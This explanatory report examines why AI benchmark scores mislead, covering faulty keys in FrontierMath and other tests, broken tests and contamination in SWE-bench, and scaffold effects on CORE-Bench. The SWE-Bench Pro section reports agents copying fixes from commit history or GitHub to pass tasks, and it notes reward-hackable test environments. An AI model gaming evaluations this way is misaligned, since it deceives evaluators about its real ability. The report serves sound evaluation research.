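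Before the repair, the best score on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 had risen from 29% to 52% in about six months. But between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro it rose by only 2.4 points, and on Tier 4 by 1.6. Both gains were smaller than the standard error of a single score, which was about 3 points on Tiers 1–3 and 7 on Tier 4, so anyone who looked only at these two models could reasonably have thought progress had stopped. Less than two months later, the best scores were close to 90%.

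### Never solved, faulty, or both

In Tiers 1–3, about as many problems were faulty as were unsolved, but this does not show that they were the same problems. By October 2025, 125 of the 290 private problems remained unsolved by any model, and the audit found errors in 118 to 128 of the 290 (the range allows for corrections to the ten public problems). If the two groups were the same, the models of 2025 would have already solved nearly every sound problem in those tiers at least once.

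Matching totals don't show that the groups match, however. The changelog gives only the number of corrections and removals, so the overlap could be nearly complete or quite small. Epoch AI thought the models of 2025 might eventually have earned credit on 70% of the problems. If so, those problems must have included at least 31 of the faulty ones, and the groups don't match perfectly. But the 70% was partly guesswork, so this is suggestive at best. It doesn't help much that models solved fewer problems in the harder tiers. That would be expected if difficulty was the obstacle, but authors may also make more mistakes in harder problems.

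Tier 4 offers firmer evidence that faulty problems don't explain every failure. Shortly before the audit, 28 of its 48 private problems had never been solved by any model in any run. The audit found faults in at most 19 private problems, so even if all of those were among the 28, at least nine unsolved problems were sound. Models have since solved those too. According to 量子位, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in the corrected Tier 4 in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The models had therefore failed on at least nine problems because the mathematics was too hard for them or because the conditions of the runs limited them.

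Faulty problems and hard problems can look alike in benchmark results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faults found in January 2026. In one Tier 4 problem the grader was wrong, and when Epoch AI re-marked the stored answers, it found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem after all. In the other, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch AI corrected it and retested every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, but only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 on its "high" setting got it right. The second problem had therefore been both faulty and too hard for most of the retested models.

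A public problem had a similar defect. Several models answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed, but the author had meant to print a different problem. Models are very unlikely to agree on a twelve-digit number by chance, so when several give the same one and it differs from the key, it is worth rechecking the key.

Such agreement is still only a reason to check the key, because models that share a tempting assumption may well share a wrong answer when the key is right. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* discusses a problem that was then unsolved. The problem's author suggests that models fail it because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. The author had met the same problem in research and found that the truth was subtler.

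Pass@N can also overstate what models can do. The combinatorics researcher Jay Pantone judged that models had solved two of his Tier 4 problems validly but with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about, which let it skip much of the intended work. These are real solutions, but weaker evidence that the model could have done the mathematics the author intended.

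Memorised keys would be a more serious problem, especially as OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it. Before the audit, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. If its models had memorised these, they should have done better on them than on the 20 that Epoch AI kept back. GPT-5.2 Pro did worse, solving 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. GPT-5.4 Pro also did worse on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 private problems but the solutions to only 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. These comparisons cover only two models, and neither is GPT-6.1 Sol. That model scored 100% on Tier 4, matching all 41 remaining keys. The simplest explanation for its score is that the corrected keys are right and the model can solve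 the problems.

### How a hard test collects faulty items

An error rate of 42% seems surprisingly high for problems that experts wrote and vetted. Part of the reason is that the problems are hard to check. In some benchmarks, the way the makers choose items also contributes to the errors.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from many academic fields, accepted a question only if leading models of the time had failed it. A question with a wrong answer key almost always passes this filter. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and models can solve 80% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, the filter lets through all 50 faulty questions but only 190 of the 950 sound ones. The filter alone raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

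This benchmark's record is consistent with such an effect. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with the published literature. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a review of the full set, accepted 641 questions unchanged and another 1,170 after revision, and left 689 as uncertain. Seven leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark. They gained 30 to 40 points on the questions that originally had a wrong problem statement or answer.

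These counts can't be put directly into the ceiling formula. Only 26% of the questions passed unchanged, but the ceiling must be higher than that, since Google reported 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original set in February 2026. Many of the questions marked "uncertain" may have correct keys that the reviewers could not confirm, and some revisions did not change the answer.

GPQA Diamond, by contrast, is a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists answered correctly and most skilled non-specialists got wrong. This filter should remove many bad keys. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that roughly 90% to 95% of the questions were valid. The ceiling is between 95% and about 96% if 5% are invalid, and between 90% and 92.5% if 10% are invalid, depending on whether the right answer is among the options.

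Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on this test. If 5% of the questions are invalid, the model is within two points of the ceiling, and further improvement would barely show. If 10% are invalid, it is above the ceiling and must have matched more of the bad keys than guessing would explain. We can't tell from the score alone which is true. In either case, a gap of a point or two between leading models is only two to four questions, which is poor evidence that one knows more science than the other.

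### Older relabelling studies

Researchers had found false ceilings on much easier tests. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had experts check 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contained errors. But they found errors in 57% of the virology questions, so an average across subjects can hide a section that measures almost nothing.

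Faulty items matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the failures. On a test of 1,000 items with 50 wrong answer keys, a model that solves 60% of the sound items fails 430 items, and 12% of these are faulty. A model that solves 98% of the sound items fails only 69, and 72% of these are faulty. GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, had reached this stage by 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 errors on it. On GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version by Vendrow and colleagues (2025), Claude made 2 errors and Llama made 17.

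Relabelling a benchmark can also show that progress was slower than it seemed. ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, gives each photograph a single label, even when it shows several objects. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6% of the labels in its validation set were wrong. When Beyer and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, they found that recent models' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the original ones. Part of the apparent progress had come from models learning the quirks of the original labels.

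## How over-strict tests and memorised solutions distort a coding benchmark

Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, so a coding benchmark runs the changed program through automatic tests rather than checking for a single correct answer, as FrontierMath does. These tests can reject good code or accept bad code, and a model can sometimes pass them by remembering or looking up the original fix. SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, has had all of these problems. The best score on one version almost stopped rising, while the best score on its successor more than tripled in eight months.

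### How hidden tests mark a code change

SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task is based on a reported problem, or "issue", that a programmer later fixed, submitting tests along with the fix. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, meaning a set of edits that solves the problem.

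Two groups of tests then run on the patched code, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. One group fails on the old code and passes with the original fix, so it should show whether the model has solved the problem. The other passes before and after the fix and should show whether the model has broken anything else. The model sees neither group, and its patch must pass every test in both.

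The programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, often after a discussion that the issue does not record. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing the change. Nothing given to the model indicates that the code should give a warning or how to word it.

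In 2024 OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks for such faults. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or 3 from even one developer. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. From the remaining tasks, about 540, it chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longest ones as it could. The best score of its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar length, which suggests that the screen had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

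The developers did not systematically check for the opposite fault, tests that accept bad patches, so such tests could survive the screen. *RoboBugBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for repairing robot software, points out that the screen measured only whether tests wrongly reject a valid patch.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

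In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow, meaning they enforced details of the original fix that a correct solution does not need. One such task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show the data types that programmers have declared. The original fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function, but its name does not appear in the issue. A model can make the diagrams work perfectly and still fail, because the test file crashes when the import fails.

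In another 26 tasks, the tests were too broad and checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for. For example, one change to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. The last seven tasks had other faults.

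If nobody can honestly pass these 82 tasks and the other 418 are sound, the ceiling formula for wrong answer keys gives a maximum score of 83.6%. The leading model was then less than three points below that maximum, which would explain why scores rose more slowly even if skill kept improving at the same pace.

That ceiling is only a rough estimate. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had not passed them consistently, so the 59.4% cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Over-strict tests are probably uncommon among them because o3 passed them consistently, but it may have passed some from memory. The 59.4% also includes tasks that were extremely difficult but not impossible. For example, a model that has learned how pylint's developers name things might guess `get_annotation`.

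Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had found fewer faults eight months earlier in an independent audit for Epoch AI. The top five leaderboard entries had all failed the same 85 tasks. Brand and Denain examined 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which implies a ceiling on scores of 90% to 95%. They had counted doubtful cases as invalid to get an upper bound, so their result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 16.4%.

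Models have since passed both estimates. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and six other models at 95% or more. That month, Dong and colleagues compared ten agents that scored 76% to 80%. They evidently took these agents from a list that lacked the higher results, so the stagnation they found may partly reflect missing entries.

Claude Opus 5's score of 97% means that it solved 485 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit had classed 82 of the 500 as faulty. Even if the model solved all 418 of the others, it must also have passed at least 67 of those 82. Either OpenAI counted too many tasks as faulty, or the model had obtained details that the task descriptions leave out.

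### Evidence that models remember the fixes

OpenAI had noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, which was correct.

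For a broader check, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and tests, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to draw out details. All three reproduced at least some of the original material. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash returned the fix for a bug in how Django checks usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another project word for word.

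OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could recall. A model that can recall a fix when questioned also may not rely on memory when it solves the task, though other researchers have looked for signs that models do.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model named a correct file for 76% of the Verified tasks. On similar tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including pandas and PyTorch, the best result was 53%. Those projects were probably in the training data too, so general exposure to famous code does not easily explain the gap. However, some projects have more predictable file names than others.

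In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment by disguising the code. Before doing so, they had experts reveal each issue to a model piece by piece and watch for the model mentioning details it had not yet been given. For every model they tested, more than 65% of the Verified tasks showed signs of leakage, and for more than 18% the model recalled parts of the actual patch or tests. They then renamed the projects' files, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug, all without changing what the program did. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models for which they tested it separately, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.

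Unfamiliar names might make any project harder to work on, even without memorised solutions. As a control, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On Verified, it had lost about a quarter of its successes when the tasks were disguised, which would be four or five of the 19 here. The result gives the researchers some support, but the control is small. The disguise also removes ordinary familiarity with Django, which helps human experts too, so the 6 to 14 points should not be read as the share of the score that comes from memorised solutions.

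According to *Section 6*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic filtered out results that looked memorised, and the model's gains on SWE-bench remained at every filtering threshold. This makes it less likely that recall explains most of the recent progress. But a single remembered name is much harder to detect than a copied patch, and remembering one name is enough to pass the pylint task.

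### How recall can outweigh skill

Memory matters most on the faulty tasks, where skill alone is not enough. A simple model of the benchmark treats a pass on a sound task as a sign of skill and a pass on a faulty one as a sign of leaked detail, meaning knowledge of what the hidden tests require. Then:

Gain in score = (sound share × gain in skill) + (faulty share × gain in leaked detail)

In the next table, skill is the percentage of sound tasks a model solves, and leaked detail is the percentage of faulty tasks whose missing requirement it has memorised. The shares of sound and faulty tasks, 0.836 and 0.164, come from OpenAI's audit. The figures for the models are invented.

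| | Skill | Leaked detail | Points from skill | Points from leaked detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early progress | 40% to 70% | 5% to 20% | 25.1 | 2.5 |
| Late progress | 90% to 95% | 20% to 50% | 4.2 | 4.9 |

In the early period, skill accounts for about 91% of the gain in score, so the score is a good guide to progress. In the late period, it accounts for only 46%. The tests are as flawed as before, but the models have little left to gain on the sound tasks.

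Faulty tests produce a Goodhart effect in the strict sense only when people select for the score. Suppose a laboratory is choosing between two versions of a model. Version A has 95% skill and 20% leaked detail, and scores 82.7%. Version B has 90% skill and 50% leaked detail, and scores 83.4%. If the laboratory chooses by score, it releases B, the less skilled version. When versions differed by tens of points in skill, recall of leaked details could seldom reverse their order, but selecting for the score has now weakened its link to skill.

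This can happen without cheating, because developers train on public code to teach models to program, and that code includes the leaked details. A developer that carefully removes the benchmark's tasks from its training data loses points relative to one that does not. If the careful developer replaced version B with version A, its model's skill would rise by five points but the model's score would fall by 0.7, and outsiders would see a stall.

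In real models, the two terms do not cleanly separate skill from memory. Memory can also help on sound tasks, so the first term can overstate skill. A good programmer can sometimes infer an unstated requirement from a project's conventions, so the second term can include some skill. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, and it stopped reporting the score. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that a gain of a few points near the ceiling could come from either skill or memory.

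### The recommended successor

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, from the data and evaluation company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 actively maintained projects. Some would take a professional hours or days. Each task comes with a written list of requirements as well as the problem description, which should prevent failures like the one on the pylint task. Deng and Da presented the benchmark as human-verified and resistant to contamination, and the models they tested scored below 45%.

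The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

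The faults were of four main kinds. Some tests were too strict, and some were so weak that incomplete work could pass. Some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and some were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project. The description asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the description failed.

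OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it, and this time it named no replacement. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) gives the date of the withdrawal as 8 July 2026.

### How a score can exceed its ceiling

If nobody could pass a broken task, the highest possible score on SWE-Bench Pro would be about 73% by the agents' count of broken tasks and 66% by the engineers'. The best score was already 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents called broken, and at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken.

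The best score is above the ceilings implied by the two reviews partly because weak tests do not lower the ceiling. Weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. If those tasks are not counted as faulty, the two reviews imply similar ceilings, about 77% and 75%, but the best score is still higher than both.

Weak tests may also be much more common than these figures suggest. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write tougher tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that the original tests had accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. In one task, Django has to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests tried only a password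 that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed. Yu and colleagues also toughened the tests for a similar share of tasks in a sample from SWE-Bench Pro.

But tougher tests can repeat the pylint mistake. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found new tests tied to details of the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation. The reliability of the 19.8% figure depends on the tests that remained.

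Contamination can also lift a score above the ceiling, because the original fixes are public and models may have seen them in training. This was probably a smaller factor on SWE-Bench Pro than on Verified. When OpenAI checked in February whether models had memorised any of SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

Agents could also look up the answer. Each one worked in a container, an isolated copy of the project, and the containers for SWE-Bench Pro included the project's full commit history, which records every change, including the fix. VentureBeat describes a May 2026 audit by the startup Datacurve, in which Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied the fix from the history in more than 12% of the runs reviewed. Such runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models did this in about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5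 never did.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports the same loophole and adds that agents could also fetch the fix from GitHub. The center hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own runs. According to The Decoder, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because of the copying. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three other benchmarks for version 2.1 of the index.

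Copying solutions can raise a benchmark score substantially. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of these once the site was blocked. The other 114 tasks account for almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark, which is more than enough to lift a model from below the ceiling to above 80%. However, none of these sources shows how much copying contributed to the 80.3% score.

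A rapidly rising score can therefore hide the same defects as a stalled one. Both benchmarks had over-strict tests that held scores down, and weak tests and leaked solutions that pushed them up. As a result, scores on Verified flattened near 81%, which prompted an audit. On SWE-Bench Pro, weak tests and leaked solutions combined with real progress to raise scores steeply, and the rise alone gave little reason to suspect the tests.

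The repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro shows how much the over-strict tests had understated what systems could do. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks, discarded 89 and cut off access to the original fixes. The best score on the remaining 642 tasks was 99.4%, even though agents could no longer look up the answers. Among 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system tested on the old version had failed 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. But models may still remember the fixes from training, and some tests are still too weak. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that wrong patches could pass on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

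### Who audited the benchmarks

OpenAI develops models that these benchmarks rank, so it has a stake in which ones people trust. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76. But OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, so both audits exposed its own misjudgements. Its evidence of contamination included its own models.

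Other groups have examined SWE-Bench Pro with different methods. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), for example, examined it because its own benchmark needed tasks with trustworthy tests.

| Audit | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents | Automated filter, then agents and a researcher on 286 tasks | 27.4% of tasks broken |
| OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 tasks, five engineers each | 34.1% of tasks broken |
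| Datacurve | 30 random tasks, with a language model judging the runs | About a third of verdicts wrong |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Quality score from a language model, with human review | 37% of tasks below the threshold |
| Dan and colleagues | Agents and 23 engineers, covering all 731 tasks | 66% of tasks repaired or removed |

The percentages measure different things. The 66% includes 223 tasks whose only specific change was to the grading files, for example to stop irrelevant tests from running. In 156 tasks, or 21%, the main problem was requirements that the instructions omitted or the tests contradicted. OpenAI's two reviews found similar rates, 23% and 25%, once weak tests are left out. The agreement is reassuring because Dan and colleagues mostly work for Scale AI, which made the benchmark and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

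Datacurve has a commercial interest too, since it published its audit to launch DeepSWE, on which GPT-5.5 came first. But Datacurve sampled tasks at random and looked for errors in both directions, whereas OpenAI's reviewers saw only tasks that a filter had flagged. VentureBeat gives the rates as 24% for correct work rejected and 8.5% for wrong work accepted. These add up to roughly the third of runs that Datacurve considers misjudged, so they appear to be shares of all runs. If so, the benchmark understated by about 15 percentage points how often these agents produced working code. That estimate depends on the language model that judged the runs, and it counts a copied fix as working code.

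## How running conditions and marking rules hide ability

To test a model, an evaluator connects it to other software, limits how long it can work and sends its output to a grader. A formula then turns the grader's verdicts into a percentage. Each of these steps can lower a capable model's score, even on a benchmark with sound tasks and no leaked solutions. These losses are easy to mistake for limits of the model, because a run that hits a time limit gets the same zero as one in which the model didn't know what to do.

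### One model, three scores

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a published scientific paper's results from its code and data. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the code's dependencies, run the code, and answer questions about the output. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that compares models under uniform conditions, ran this test with a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop to work in.

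In November 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 had scored 51%, so a chart of HAL's results would have shown progress stopping or reversing. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and the score rose to 78%. HAL's team confirmed the result and corrected marking errors that Carlini had found, which raised the score to 95%, as Sayash Kapoor reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

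The benchmark has 45 tasks, of which Opus 4.5 passed 19 with CORE-Agent and 35 with Claude Code. The team then removed one task and re-marked others by hand, which left the model with 42 passes out of 44. Of its 23 extra passes, 16 came with the new scaffold and seven from better marking. (Kapoor mentions eight re-marked tasks, so one of them had presumably passed already.)

HAL's leaderboard gives a re-marked score only for this run, so 78% is the figure to compare with the 42% and the 51%. The corrections Kapoor describes also concern right answers that the grader had rejected. Checking a model's failures finds such cases but misses any wrong answers that the grader accepted.

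### Why the marking errors surfaced late

Because the same code can give slightly different results on different runs, CORE-Bench ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run should fall 95% of the time. With three runs, the standard formula sets the limits about five standard deviations either side of the average. If the runs give 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the grader accepts anything from about 0.66 to 0.76. But if all three runs give the same number, the interval shrinks to a single point, and an agent fails if its computer rounds the last digit differently. Other tasks had vague descriptions, and the grader failed agents that interpreted them in a valid but unexpected way.

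An over-strict grader, like a wrong answer key, lowers weak agents' scores only slightly. When the benchmark was new, the best agents scored about 20%. If the seven faults were there from the start and affected easy and hard tasks alike, an agent able to solve 20% of the 44 tasks would have lost one or two passes to them, out of about 37 failures. For Opus 4.5, the faults caused seven of its nine failures.

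Strong agents also find solutions that a benchmark's makers did not foresee. Kapoor says that Opus 4.5 often used a correct but slightly different technique, which the automatic grader marked as wrong. Kapoor thinks automatic marking was good enough up to a score of about 80%, but beyond that people had to check the remaining failures. Marking errors can also raise a model's score. Kapoor mentions that the grader for TauBench, another agent benchmark, counted empty responses as successes.

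The task that HAL removed had a different fault. It needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked, so no agent could have completed it. Benchmarks that rely on the live internet often lose tasks this way, for example when websites add puzzles to block automated visitors. Suppose a model solves 60% of such a benchmark's tasks, and a year later its successor can solve 65% of those that still work. If 8% of the tasks have stopped working in the meantime, the successor scores 59.8%, and a real improvement looks like a slight decline.

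### No scaffold is neutral

HAL had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled, so one scaffold could be used to compare all models. The results for four Claude models contradict this assumption.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |

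Opus 4.1 came first of the four models with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. It solved four fewer tasks with Claude Code, which could easily be chance, since each figure comes from a single run and the loss is smaller than its standard error. The other Opus model solved 16 more. The difference between the two changes is much less likely to be chance, at about three times its standard error, so Claude Code evidently helps some models more than others.

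Kapoor guesses that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Agent without those instructions would help show which guess is right. Higher spending does not seem to explain the difference. According to HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the Claude Code run of Opus 4.5 cost $87, while two runs that scored 42% cost $153 and $169.

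The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found similar effects on SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark whose faulty tests OpenAI later exposed. CAIS ran every model on Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, and also ran some GPT models on OpenAI's Codex. The last column gives the developers' published scores.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
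| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not reported | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not reported | 51.6% |

Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points on the shared scaffold, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures. The apparent gain from using a larger model also depends on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 leads its mini version by 12 points on Terminus-2 but by only 4 on Codex. The plain scaffold gives every model the same tools, but it favours those that work well with a bare command line.

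An evaluator therefore has to decide what the comparison is for. A company that will use Codex every day wants to know how a model performs in Codex. A researcher tracking progress over several years might prefer each model's best available scaffold, even though some models will have had more care put into their scaffolds than others. Kapoor asks AI companies to name the scaffold they used whenever they publish a result, which most did not do at the time.

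### Limits on tokens, time and hardware

Evaluators also have to stop a run at some point. CAIS gave each agent 100 minutes, eight processors and 16 gigabytes of memory per task, so an agent that needed 110 minutes would have failed. Some evaluators also limit tokens, the short words or parts of words that models read and write. On CORE-Bench, HAL's highest setting for most reasoning models allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

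A token limit can cause failures that look like bad reasoning. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which introduces simulated environments for testing scientific discovery, allowed its main test model 16,384 tokens per decision, and this limit cut off 27% of the model's decisions. On the hardest tasks, between 83% and 90% of the model's failures ended in a definite wrong answer. The model may have reasoned badly or run out of tokens to check its answers, and the paper acknowledges that its data cannot separate the two causes. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of 84 hard tasks, compared with 32 for the capped model. But Sol ran in Codex with a high effort setting, so the gap reflects the running conditions as well as the models.

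### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers, started a much more public argument about whether a test had measured the models' limits or its own. The study tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

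Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models' reasoning also began to get shorter, although most were far below the 64,000-token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

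Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the experiment for the models' failures. With a boat that holds three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, so the study had marked models down for not solving unsolvable puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks at most. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Most attempts succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models could program a textbook algorithm, but not that they could carry out its steps themselves, as the original study had required.

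In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They argued that the main finding still held because accuracy collapsed well before the models reached the token limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. In River Crossing, accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Lawsen accepts that the models failed before they reached the limit and suggests that they cut long answers short, as when one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But cutting an answer short can't explain an illegal move near the start of a list of moves.

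Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials at each puzzle size. Given only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model handled even 100 pairs with a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a far smaller puzzle with very few valid solutions. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

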